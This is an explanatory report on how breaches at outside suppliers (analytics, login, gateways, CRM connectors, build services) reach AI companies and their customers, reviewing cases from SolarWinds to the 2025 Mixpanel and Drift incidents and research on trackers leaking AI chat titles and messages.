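# Third-party vendor and integration compromises reaching AI companies and their customers

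## What AI companies and their customers hand to outside suppliers

A third-party compromise is a break-in at one company that exposes the data or systems of the companies it serves. Mixpanel, an analytics firm, measured how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. In November 2025 an intruder broke into Mixpanel and exported a file of user records. OpenAI's customers learned from emails and from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the file might contain their names, email addresses and rough locations.

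OpenAI, not those customers, had chosen Mixpanel and sent it the data as a routine part of running a website. Mixpanel was one of OpenAI's suppliers, or vendors, which are outside companies whose services or software another company uses. The people and firms in the file were downstream victims, meaning they were harmed through a supplier whose security they had no say in. A typical AI product depends on many such suppliers, which hold very different things.

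### One request through a support assistant

Tarrow is an invented company that sells water filters and has an AI assistant for customers on its website. One customer, who thinks Tarrow has charged her twice, opens the page to ask for a refund.

Before she types anything, the page loads a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code from an analytics supplier. The code runs in her browser and sends the supplier her operating system, browser, approximate location and Tarrow account number, along with the site she came from. It also sends her name and email address if Tarrow has set it up that way. Mixpanel held much the same fields for OpenAI. The code can also read data it isn't meant to collect. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Hardt (2012) told developers to keep analytics scripts off the page a browser returns to after an authorization step, because any script there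 can read the credentials in the page's address.

She then logs in. Tarrow rents its login service from a supplier so it doesn't have to store passwords itself. The supplier holds her email address and login history, and confirms her identity to Tarrow's site.

Her question next goes to a gateway, a service that passes requests to several model providers. Tarrow uses models from two companies, so the gateway holds two API keys, secret strings that identify Tarrow's paying account with each company. The gateway also handles the full text of every question and answer. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* warns customers that uploading a key to an outside tool gives the tool's developer access to their account.

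The gateway forwards the question to an inference provider, which runs the model on its own machines. Along with the question, the provider receives Tarrow's standing instructions to the assistant, the earlier messages in the conversation, and any records the assistant has looked up. It may store all of this for a while unless Tarrow has a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after answering.

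To check the double charge, the assistant needs her order history, which Tarrow keeps in its customer relationship management system (CRM), a rented service such as Salesforce that holds contacts, sales records and support cases. Tarrow pays a connector company for a standing integration between the assistant and the CRM because it did not want to write one itself. The connector company keeps a token that gives it access to the CRM, and uses it to fetch her record and pass it to the assistant.

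The last component is the assistant's own program, which runs on Tarrow's servers. Tarrow's engineers wrote some of it and took the rest from open-source packages. The packages' developers receive no data when the customer asks her question, but their code runs with the same permissions as Tarrow's own. It can read her message and the program's environment variables, which are settings where developers often put passwords and keys. Both Anthropic and OpenAI recommend environment variables for API keys. This keeps a key out of published source code but doesn't protect it from a hostile package already running in the program.

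The sales-software company Rox lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq and Baseten as AI suppliers in its *Data Subprocessor List*, updated in March 2026, with zero data retention at each. It also lists Amazon and Google for cloud hosting.

### Four positions a supplier can occupy

What an attacker gains from a supplier depends mostly on where the supplier sits, and Tarrow's suppliers sit in four kinds of place.

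Some suppliers hold a copy of their customers' data. An intruder at the analytics service gets whatever Tarrow sent there that the service has not yet deleted. Nobody can undo that loss, but it is limited to the copy. Such suppliers attract intruders because they hold many customers' data in one place. Mixpanel says it serves more than 11,000 corporate customers, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

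Other suppliers hold a credential to someone else's system. The connector might store almost nothing about Tarrow's customers and still be worth attacking, because a thief who steals its token can take current records from the CRM for as long as the token works. Thieves did this in August 2025 with tokens from Drift, a sales chat agent. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the thieves exported data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and then searched it for more passwords and keys.

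An intruder who compromises a supplier that carries requests, such as the gateway, can read and change messages as they pass, including ones that nobody stores. The customer asking for a refund could get a reply with a false payment link in it. Zero data retention offers little protection here because it only limits what a provider keeps, and someone inside the provider can still watch the traffic.

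Suppliers in the remaining position provide code that runs inside the company. An attacker who alters a package or the analytics script can run his own instructions on Tarrow's servers or in its customers' browsers. Running code on a server probably gives the widest access of all, since the code can reach whatever the program can reach, including credentials for other suppliers. Attackers also move between positions. *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in the catalogue of attack methods kept by the American research organisation MITRE, records that the Shai-Hulud worm used stolen publishing tokens to alter software packages.

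One supplier can be in several of these places at once, and most of Tarrow's are:

| Supplier | Copy of data | Credential to another system | Carries requests | Code inside Tarrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics service | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the web page |
| Login service | Yes | Yes, it can vouch for any user | Logins only | If Tarrow installs its SDK |
| Gateway | If it keeps logs | Yes, the model API keys | Yes | Only if Tarrow runs the software itself |
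| Inference provider | Unless zero data retention applies | No | Yes | If Tarrow installs its SDK |
| Connector | Sometimes | Yes, the CRM tokens | Yes | No |
| CRM | Yes | Sometimes, in the text of support cases | No | No |
| Package authors | No | No | No | Yes |

### How an OAuth grant works

The connector gets into the CRM by way of OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without the user's password. Before OAuth, as Hardt explains, people simply gave outside applications their passwords. Every application then had to store the password and had the run of the whole account. The owner could shut one application out only by changing the password, which shut out all the others as well. OAuth gives each application a credential of its own. For Tarrow it goes like this:

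1. An administrator at Tarrow clicks "connect" in the connector's settings. The connector sends her browser to the CRM's login page with a list of the scopes it wants, meaning the actions and data that the permission will cover. She logs in there, with her password and her second factor, and approves. The connector never sees the password.
2. The CRM sends her browser back to the connector with a one-time code. The connector's server presents the code, along with a secret that identifies the connector itself, and receives an access token and usually a refresh token.
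3. Each time the assistant needs a record, the connector attaches the access token to its request. The CRM checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request, then returns the data.
4. The access token expires, often soon. In an example by Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard on the use of such tokens, it lasts an hour. The connector then presents the refresh token and gets a new access token. The administrator need not be there.
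5. The arrangement goes on until the refresh token expires or someone revokes the grant. Tarrow's administrator can do it, or the companies at either end can. In the Drift case Salesloft, which owned Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of the application's tokens on 20 August 2025.

The common scopes are broad, though narrower ones exist. Salesforce's *Scope Parameter Values* lists `api`, which lets other programs access the user's account, and `full`, which covers all data the user can reach. A `full` grant therefore covers more data if a senior administrator approves it than if a junior salesperson does. Another scope, `refresh_token`, lets the application work with the data while the user is offline. In recent versions of Salesforce's kit for mobile apps, an app that requests no particular scopes gets every scope the server's settings allow, which can be more than it needs.

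A stolen token is so useful because a person takes part only in the first step, when the administrator's password and second factor protect the act of consent. After that, the CRM checks only the token. This is usually a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as one that any party holding it can use just as any other holder can. MITRE notes that direct access with a token bypasses the second factor, may survive a password change, and is hard to spot because it can look like normal work by the application. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, guidance published in January 2025 by the internet's main standards body, permits the system's operator to end the grant automatically when the password changes but does not require it. *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025), from the security firm Rapid7, warned Salesforce customers that a thief with a stolen token has the same privileges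 as the legitimate application and may set off none of the usual alarms.

A stolen access token works until it expires, but an attacker with a stolen refresh token can get new access tokens. MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token* notes that this happens without prompting the user. The IETF calls refresh tokens an attractive target because each represents the full scope of the original grant.

If the connector runs on a server, the CRM should accept a refresh token only together with the connector's own secret. That stops a thief who found the token in a log file. It does much less against a thief inside the connector's systems, the case that matters most here, because the secret may be stored close to the tokens. The secret is still useful after a theft. Hardt observes that changing it is much faster than revoking a whole set of stolen refresh tokens.

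### How an API key differs

An API key is cruder. An engineer at Tarrow only has to create one on the model provider's website and paste it into the gateway. No user sees a consent screen, and the key doesn't need refreshing. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* defines a key as a unique code that identifies a customer's requests. Like a bearer token, it generally works for whoever has it.

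A thief who steals the connector's token can read Tarrow's customer records, while one who steals the gateway's key can run models at Tarrow's expense. Anthropic compares a key to a credit card number, and OpenAI lists unexpected charges, an exhausted quota, interrupted service and data loss among the results of a stolen key.

Revoking an OAuth grant cuts off one application, whereas deleting a key cuts off every program that shares it, and the company then has to replace the key in each one. Anthropic therefore advises using a separate key for each purpose. Keys also need not expire, so one may still work after everyone has forgotten it. OpenAI now lets customers set expiry dates and permissions on keys, and for some programs it recommends short-lived tokens instead of a stored key.

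### Whose breach it is

"This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems," OpenAI wrote of the Mixpanel incident, and nothing that has come out since contradicts it. That statement covers whose computers the intruder entered, but customers mostly want to know whose data was taken. If a supplier holds a copy of a company's data, an intruder can take it without entering the company's own systems.

When a supplier holds a credential, a customer's data can be stolen without a compromise of the platform that stores it. Larsen and colleagues reported that the Drift thefts did not result from a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. They also reported no compromise of Google Workspace, Google's email and office service, though the thieves used Drift's tokens to access email in a very small number of Workspace customers' accounts. Both platforms worked as designed, returning the data when they received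 valid tokens.

A break-in at OpenAI itself might have exposed chats, API keys and payment details. The Mixpanel file contained none of these, so OpenAI could tell customers they didn't need to change their keys. But it also warned them to expect convincing phishing messages, and an attacker who has a customer's name, email address and account number can write one just as well whether the data came from OpenAI or Mixpanel.

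Contracts call a supplier a subprocessor if it handles personal data for a company that is itself handling the data for its customers. If Tarrow sends customers' messages to OpenAI, and OpenAI stores them with the data-warehousing firm Snowflake, Snowflake is a subprocessor. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, in force since January 2026, OpenAI must announce new subprocessors, customers have 30 days to object, and OpenAI is liable for its subprocessors' failures as it would be for its own, up to the contract's liability limits. The addendum's definition of a personal data breach expressly includes data held by subprocessors. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* defines a security breach as "a breach of Anthropic’s security". On that definition alone, a customer whose data leaked from one of Anthropic's suppliers might first have to argue that the supplier's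 security counted as Anthropic's.

The lists of these suppliers are public and getting longer. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025), effective that April, had 12 outside companies. Its *Sub-processor list* of June 2026 had 19, and five of the seven new companies provide computing infrastructure. Others on the list handle work such as login, customer support and content moderation. Companies on the list also have their own suppliers. Cloudflare, for example, delivers web content for OpenAI and uses Salesforce and Zendesk for its own customer support.

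OpenAI's April 2025 list included Snowflake, Okta and Salesforce but not Mixpanel, which seven months later lost the names and email addresses of developers who used OpenAI's product. The list covers only companies that process "Customer Data", which in the current addendum means personal data that OpenAI processes on a customer's behalf. That definition probably excludes records of who visits OpenAI's own website, which OpenAI gathers to understand how people use its product.

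## Supplier compromises before generative AI

Most suppliers behind AI products provide services that software companies were already buying in 2020, and attackers were exploiting such suppliers well before assistants like Tarrow's became common. In eight break-ins disclosed between 2020 and 2023, attackers reached their victims through altered updates, stolen credentials, file-transfer software and customer-support systems.

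### Altered updates: SolarWinds and 3CX

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations install on their own servers to monitor their networks. Much of the US federal government used it.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had tampered with its build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into a finished product and publishes it. They left Orion's source code unchanged, but a hidden program in the pipeline added a backdoor during each Orion build. Customers received the backdoor in ordinary updates released between March and June 2020.

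The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' email and development systems for at least nine months when they tried out the method in October 2019. By the time SolarWinds disclosed the attack on 13 December 2020, they had been inside the company for nearly two years. Their spying on customers had gone unnoticed for almost nine months, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in. The three explanations it considered most likely were an unknown flaw in another company's product, a guessed password and a deceived employee.

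About 33,000 customers used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 may have installed the altered version, according to a SolarWinds filing that Krebs on Security (2020) reported. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, though some news reports had treated 18,000 as the number of victims. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others had installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Very few of the remaining servers had exchanged traffic with the attackers' own server.

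SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, and it estimated this one from a sample of internet lookup records. But the US government had already reached a similar view. In the *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three other agencies attributed the operation to an actor "likely Russian in origin". They believed that far fewer than 18,000 had suffered further intrusion, and had identified fewer than ten government agencies among them.

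The other customers still had to respond, because an organisation with a backdoor on its server can't assume that nobody used it. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected Orion products, even if they found no sign of an intruder.

3CX makes software for business phone calls and has more than 600,000 customers. In late March 2023, it disclosed that attackers had added code to its Windows and Mac apps that let them run programs on any machine with the app installed. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the security firm Mandiant traced the compromise to a 3CX employee who in 2022 installed a tampered copy of X_TRADER, a discontinued program for trading on financial markets. That gave the attackers access to 3CX's network at least about three months before the disclosure, and from there they reached the systems that built its apps.

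MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes the 3CX compromise as the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise triggering another. The entry says the attack affected "a subset of systems" but doesn't give a number of victims. It adds that the attackers later targeted defence and cryptocurrency organisations.

Trading Technologies, which made X_TRADER, rejected the label. In Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, its spokesperson said that it had never supplied 3CX with software and that the two companies had no relationship. This fairly describes the contracts, but it makes the case more worrying for anyone who vets suppliers, because a review of 3CX's suppliers would have missed X_TRADER.

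### Keys taken from build services: Codecov, Heroku and CircleCI

A build pipeline is also a good place to steal credentials because it needs keys to fetch source code, run tests and publish the result. Developers usually supply these keys as environment variables.

Codecov measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers ran a Codecov script in their pipelines to upload the results, and many pipelines downloaded the script from Codecov's website. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* explains that the company had left a storage key in a public Docker image, a packaged copy of its software for customers to run themselves. An attacker extracted the key and used it to change the script, which then sent each pipeline's environment variables, including any credentials stored in them, to an outside server. Because the script ran inside customers' pipelines, it could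 expose credentials that Codecov itself did not hold.

According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the first change came on 31 January 2021, and the altered script was available during 108 separate periods over the next two months. On 1 April a customer found that the script's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, did not match the one Codecov had published. Codecov had always offered this check but admitted that it had not properly documented it. It told customers about the breach two weeks after the customer's discovery.

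Neither of Codecov's reports gives a number of victims. One was Rapid7, where the attackers got at some source code, Security Magazine reported.

Many customers of Heroku, a hosting service owned by Salesforce, connected it to GitHub, where they kept their source code, so that Heroku could fetch and run new versions. Heroku stored a credential for each connection, called an OAuth token, in a database. On 7 April 2022, an attacker downloaded the tokens.

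According to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review*, the attacker got in with an automated Heroku account's token, which was stored in an archived repository of Heroku's code. Heroku believes the attacker reached that repository through another company's integration, which would make Heroku a downstream victim too, but it could not confirm which integration.

The attacker used the stolen tokens to list users' organisations, chose some of them, then listed their private repositories and copied a selection. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reported that the attacker had copied repositories from dozens of organisations and might be searching the code for more secrets.

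The thief found access keys for Amazon's cloud in the private repositories of npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, and used one to get into npm's infrastructure. GitHub detected the intrusion on 12 April, five days after the theft at Heroku, and initially assessed that the thief had obtained no user account data. Six weeks later, GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) reported that the thief had taken the usernames, email addresses and password hashes of about 100,000 people from a 2015 archive, along with descriptions of every private package as of April 2021.

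The thief had access to the storage that held npm's packages, and altering a popular one would have put hostile code inside many companies. GitHub checked every version of every package and was confident that none had changed.

Travis CI, a build service, disputes part of this account. GitHub had "high confidence" that the attacker also stole tokens issued to Travis CI's application and used the tokens from both companies to download private code. In its *SECURITY BULLETIN*, Travis CI maintained that the attacker had taken only a key linking Heroku to Travis CI, which gave no access to customers' repositories. GitHub is better placed to know what was downloaded from its platform, but it published one total for both suppliers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss came through Travis CI.

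The standard GitHub scope also gave Heroku "greater access than we need", including the ability to write to repositories, as the company acknowledged in *Plans to Re-enable the GitHub Integration* (2022). Heroku was exploring narrower permissions with GitHub, but customers were waiting, and in late May it restored the connection with the old ones.

On 16 December 2022, malware infected the laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, another build service, and stole a browser session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The engineer could create access tokens for CircleCI's live systems, so the attacker could too. On 22 December the attacker copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted its customers' secrets, but the attacker also took the encryption keys from the memory of a running program.

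A customer noticed suspicious activity on its GitHub account and alerted CircleCI on 29 December 2022. On 4 January 2023, CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. When it published its findings later that month, fewer than five customers had reported misuse of their secrets. The true number is probably higher, because thieves use stolen keys on other companies' systems, where CircleCI acknowledged it could not see the misuse.

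Customers whose keys were not misused still had to replace them. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records that the ministry completed the repair on its shared hosting platform 673 hours (about four weeks) after CircleCI's warning.

Codecov and CircleCI learned of their breaches from customers, and Heroku learned of its breach from GitHub. Even with help from outside investigators, Heroku did not discover until 16 May that the attacker had copied a second database, which held customers' pipeline settings, on the same day as the tokens.

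### Copies of data: MOVEit

MOVEit Transfer is a program for sending and receiving sensitive files. Customers install it on their own machines, and its maker, Progress Software, has no connection to those copies. Progress says in its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *PROGRESS SOFTWARE CORP /MA 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), that it cannot see what files customers hold, which version they run or whether they have applied a security fix.

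In May 2023 the ransomware group Cl0p began using a flaw in MOVEit that its maker, Progress Software, did not know about, and copied files from hundreds of installations. The thefts had started by 27 May. On the evening of 28 May a customer called Progress about unusual activity. Progress found the flaw on 30 May and released a fix the next day.

The MOVEit breach was one of the most quickly discovered of the eight cases, but the discovery still came too late for thousands of organisations. By May 2024, Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* had counted 2,771 affected organisations and 95.8 million people, with some people counted more than once. Cl0p wanted data it could threaten to publish, so it took as much as it could before a fix was released, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had spent months choosing a few targets to spy on.

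So many organisations were affected partly because many of those running MOVEit were suppliers themselves. Emsisoft describes victims that used a vendor, which used a contractor, which used a subcontractor, which used MOVEit. The pension manager TIAA had the data of 2.6 million people exposed through its vendor PBI Research Services. Some universities were affected through TIAA and, separately, through the National Student Clearinghouse.

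Of the eight cases, MOVEit is the closest to an attack on a supplier that carries requests, because it transfers files between organisations. But the thieves took files it had stored. None of the eight is a clear example of an intruder reading or changing messages as they passed through a supplier, so these cases are least helpful for judging gateways.

### Outsourced support: Okta

Okta, which runs login services for other companies, contracted some of its customer support to Sitel, whose engineers could open Okta customers' accounts. In January 2022, an intruder from the hacking group Lapsus$ took over one Sitel engineer's workstation.

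Late on 20 January, Okta escalated an alert from its own monitoring about the engineer's account, and it suspended the account 42 minutes later (Okta, 2022). A forensic firm hired by Sitel then investigated until 10 March. The public learned of the breach on 22 March, when Lapsus$ announced it on Telegram (CS Hub, *Okta concludes investigation following cyber compromise*).

Okta first said the breach could have affected up to 366 customers, the number whose accounts any Sitel engineer had opened over five days, but the final count was two. The intruder had controlled the Sitel workstation for 25 minutes, according to The Record's *Okta says two customers breached during January security incident*, and Okta ended its relationship with Sitel.

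Early counts like this one can be too high or too low. Okta and SolarWinds first counted everyone who might have been exposed, and later cut their figures by more than 99 percent. GitHub's count of npm users whose data was stolen rose from zero to 100,000.

In Okta's second support breach, in 2023, an attacker logged in to its customer support case system directly rather than through a contractor. The attacker used an automated account whose password an employee had probably saved to a personal Google account. Customers had uploaded browser recordings to the system to help Okta diagnose faults, and some recordings contained session tokens that still worked. In November, Okta reported that the attacker had access from 28 September to 17 October, viewed files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked sessions at five of them. The password manager company 1Password had reported suspicious activity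 on 29 September, but Okta took more than two weeks to find the cause. Okta later said the attacker had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly all the support system's users.

### What carries over to AI integrations

These methods work almost unchanged against AI suppliers and do not require a flaw in the model. An AI connector that stores customers' OAuth tokens has the same weakness as Heroku's database, as the theft of Drift's tokens confirmed in 2025. The later compromise of LiteLLM, a package for calling AI models, put environment variables at risk much as the altered Codecov script had.

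Stolen conversations are harder to deal with than stolen credentials. A Codecov customer could list its pipeline's environment variables, see which secrets were exposed and replace them. A chat archive comes with no such list, so someone has to read it to learn what was lost, and a medical history or a plan to buy a competitor can't be replaced. Okta's support recordings and the files in MOVEit posed the same problem. I expect an assistant's logs to hold more of such sensitive material than most business systems do, because people explain themselves to assistants in their own words.

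Permissions are also harder to trim for general assistants. Heroku had one narrow job, so it could compare its access with its needs and see the excess. Tarrow's refund assistant is similar, since it needs only the orders of the customer it is talking to. But an assistant meant to answer any question about a company's documents and email needs wide access, so it is much less obvious which permissions to remove.

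The 3CX case began when one employee installed one program. Where the company allows it, an employee can connect an AI tool to a work account even more easily, by approving a consent screen. The Ministry of Justice needed four weeks to recover from a breach at a supplier, even though it knew it used that supplier. A company that doesn't know about a connection can't revoke its token when the supplier announces a breach. After the Heroku thefts, GitHub advised its customers to periodically review the applications they had authorised and remove any they no longer needed.

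## Trackers and analytics code in AI chat products

An AI chat product can send data to an analytics supplier through a script in its web page. The script and how the company sets it up determine how much data the supplier receives, and so how much an intruder there could take. In May 2026, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic from 42 chat sites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside analytics and advertising firms, and nine sent users' exact words. The companies had installed the code themselves, and no break-in was involved.

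### How the code works

When someone opens a page that contains an analytics script:

1. Her browser fetches the script, usually from the supplier's server, and runs it.
2. The script waits for events, such as a click, a submitted form or a move to another page.
3. For each event it writes a record with the time, the page's address and title, and some details of the browser.
4. It attaches one or more identifiers, so that the supplier can tell which records belong to the same person.
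5. It sends the record to the supplier's server, where the company's staff can look up the results.

A phone app does much the same, except that the developer builds the supplier's SDK into the app, so a browser's ad blocker can't stop it.

The most familiar identifier is a cookie, a short string that the script stores in the browser and reads back on later visits. An app can instead use the phone's advertising identifier, which other apps may also read. Some sites also send a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the user's email address. The same address produces the same code everywhere, so a firm that receives it from both a chat site and a shoe shop can still tell that they share a customer. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, found that Perplexity sent hashed email addresses to Singular, an advertising-measurement firm.

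AI chat sites usually give each conversation its own page and generate the title from what the user asked, so a script that reads page titles collects a summary of the question. On most other websites, titles are harmless, such as "Men's Running Shoes" on a shop's page. Bekos and colleagues used a browser that logs every item a script reads, and found trackers on chat sites collecting titles by the same methods they use on any other site. You.com put the question itself in the page's address. Each time the researchers submitted a question there, Google received an average of 92 requests containing it.

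Session replay collects more data because it copies the text on the page, so that staff can play back a visit and see where people got stuck. On a chat page, that text includes the question and the answer. Jazlan and colleagues found that Clarity, Microsoft's replay service, received readable text from both sides of the conversation on Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn. Microsoft's own Copilot also uses Clarity, but there the researchers saw only message identifiers and the order in which the messages appeared.

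Ad blockers work mostly by blocking requests to servers on a list. A company can have the browser send events to the company's own server, which forwards them to the analytics supplier. The blocker then detects only a request to the site the user is already visiting. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT's page send records to chatgpt.com with fields that belong to Datadog and Statsig, two outside monitoring and testing services. Browser tests can't show where a server sends such records next, so they may undercount the outside companies that receive data.

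### One health question, two configurations

Suppose a woman logs in to a chat site and types, "I've been on sertraline for three weeks and can't sleep. Should I stop?" The site titles the conversation "Sertraline and insomnia". She sends her sister a link to the answer. The site's owner wants to know how many people use the site and whether answers arrive quickly.

| Field | Careful configuration | Careless configuration |
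|---|---|---|
| Event | "Answer shown, 4.2 seconds" | Every click, with the text she clicked on |
| Identifier | A random number used only with this supplier | Her email address or its hash, plus an advertising cookie |
| Location | Country only; the supplier discards her IP address | Her IP address |
| Page address | "/chat", with the conversation's number removed | The full address of this conversation |
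| Page title | "Chat" | "Sertraline and insomnia" |
| Page content | Nothing | A replay showing her question and the answer |
| Shared link | Opens a page with no trackers | Goes to trackers, which can open it and read everything |

Researchers have seen something close to each entry in the right-hand column on a real site.

A tracking script might not send the title of a user's conversation immediately. The script often runs before the site has generated the title, and collects it only when the user returns to the conversation. Bekos and colleagues tested nine sites one action at a time. Six disclosed the title or the question when the user submitted the question, and all nine disclosed the title when the user moved to an earlier conversation. A company that tests only the first message could wrongly conclude that its page discloses nothing.

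The shared link is probably the worst item in the table, because it can expose the whole conversation. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that several providers left conversations open to anyone with the link. Shared pages on Grok, xAI's chatbot, sent TikTok a screenshot of the conversation, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026).

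Oliveira and most of the co-authors work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid that had published an earlier version of these findings in May. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner objected that the institute had overdramatised them, because leaked addresses could open conversations only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations, and the researchers had no evidence that any tracker had read a conversation. The objection is fair for the addresses sent from ChatGPT and Claude, but it doesn't apply to titles, which a tracker can read without opening anything.

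### What researchers have measured

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of the main studies, audited the ten most popular AI browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions about the page the user is reading. The researchers used them on private pages, including a university health portal, and recorded what left the browser. Some assistants collected the entire page. Merlin also collected what users had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax agency page. Much of this data went to the assistants' own makers, but Merlin also sent the user's question to Google Analytics, and Sider and TinaMind sent identifiers for the user and the chat to Google.

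An extension can see every page its user visits, so those results are weak evidence about ordinary chat websites. In a study published in April 2026, Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 of these sites by opening a new account on each and asking one question, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen sites shared information with at least one outside company, and 15 sent out the conversation's address or identifier. Part of the leak on Genspark occurred because the site put the full question into the address it used to load Google Maps.

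Seven of the 20 services offered a private or temporary mode. The researchers repeated the test in those modes and found no names, emails or conversation content going to any outside company. Providers describe these modes mostly in terms of storage and model training, so users may be getting a protection that the providers haven't promised.

Bekos and colleagues tested more sites, 42 in all, and did more on each. Of these, 25 were general chatbots and 17 were for health, law or education. On each site they accepted all cookies, asked a harmless question and a sensitive one, and moved between the two conversations. One health site sent trackers the words "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". Of the 21 sites that disclosed conversation titles, 19 also sent the user's email address, sometimes hashed, to an outside firm, and 15 sent both to the same company.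 AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Google received more than 40 percent of the tracker requests from the general chatbots, and four companies received over 70 percent. Smaller suppliers also received data. Writesonic sent titles, questions and emails to trackers, and six companies received both a user's email and conversation content. One of the six was Mixpanel, which had been breached about six months earlier.

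Phone apps have had less attention. In May 2026, Oliveira and colleagues tested nine well-known services in Spain, covering all nine websites and the eight available Android apps. Six websites and three apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, questions or screenshots. Rijo reports that all eight apps contained Firebase, Google's kit for app developers, and that refusing cookies left 80.8 percent of third-party services active. The 80.8 percent figure may overstate the problem, because the researchers' list of advertising and tracking services includes OneTrust, whose software manages the cookie choice itself, and an active service does not necessarily receive anything about a conversation.

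Oliveira and colleagues found a tracker in every service, while Jazlan and colleagues found three sites that contacted no outside company, largely because the two teams defined third parties differently. Google's Gemini sends page titles to Google Analytics. Oliveira's team counted that as third-party contact, but Jazlan's team did not, because Google owns both products. The narrower definition is more useful for judging the risk from suppliers, since a Gemini user has already given Google the whole conversation.

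All these studies are snapshots, often based on a single session for each configuration. ChatGPT and Grok were both disclosing titles when Bekos and colleagues first tested them, but had removed the trackers responsible before the paper came out. The studies also record only what data left the browser or app, so they can't show how long a supplier kept it or whether anyone looked at it.

### What the companies disclose

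Jazlan and colleagues compared what the privacy policies of all 20 of their services said could be sent with what the services did send. Every company disclosed that it might use data for some mix of purposes such as analytics, advertising, safety and support. Eight listed only categories of recipients and did not name the outside firms that the researchers saw in the traffic.

Anthropic was one of the more specific companies. It lists many of the third parties on Claude's website and describes the types of data they get. In the tests, Intercom, which supplies the customer-support window, received the user's name and email as soon as the page loaded, even if she never opened the window. It also received a page title with words from her question. Bekos and colleagues searched for complete titles a few weeks later and did not find Claude among the sites disclosing them. They found that Claude's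 security settings allowed connections to 56 outside domains, but a domain on that list may never receive any data.

Google's disclosures for Gemini cover the same broad purposes, and the only analytics service Jazlan and colleagues saw there was Google's own. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI has argued in court that its terms and privacy policy tell users that information about their use of ChatGPT, including their prompts, may go to third parties.

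Among smaller companies, ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark each named some of their suppliers but left out Clarity, the one receiving conversation text. Several companies in the study by Bekos and colleagues said they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, but advertising code on their pages collected conversation titles or questions. The researchers suspect that these companies did not fully understand the code they had installed. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, the exception, contacted no outside company from its page and removes users' IP addresses before passing questions to model providers.

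### The 2026 lawsuits

Courts have yet to decide whether such disclosures broke the law. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user, sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 13 May 2026 on behalf of all US users of the site (PPC Land, 2026). She alleges that OpenAI passed her questions about her health and finances to Meta and Google in real time without her consent. OpenAI answers that she consented when she accepted its terms and privacy policy. As of late August, the judge had not ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

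The published tests support a narrower claim than the one in her complaint. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send a conversation identifier to an outside company, but no words from the question. Bekos and colleagues saw it send Meta the title, but not the full question. Neither test can show what ChatGPT sent in 2025, a year her complaint also covers.

OpenAI's defence depends on whether users had fair notice of the terms, and xAI has already lost an argument on that point in a privacy suit by a Grok user. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. That ruling was about where the case should be heard, and OpenAI's screens may differ.

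Perplexity faces a similar suit. An anonymous user alleged on 31 March that trackers sent his conversations to Meta and Google, even in the site's "incognito" mode. Perplexity told the Mountain View Voice that it had not been served with any such lawsuit, so it could not verify its existence or claims. Jazlan and colleagues found no such sharing in Perplexity's private mode. But Perplexity appears to have removed a Meta tracker in April, as ndurner notes, so they may have tested the site after that change.

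### Whether analytics needs names or messages

Companies have sound reasons to run analytics. Without it, they may not learn that the send button fails on one model of phone, or that most new users leave after a single question. Detecting these problems doesn't seem to require names, email addresses or any message text.

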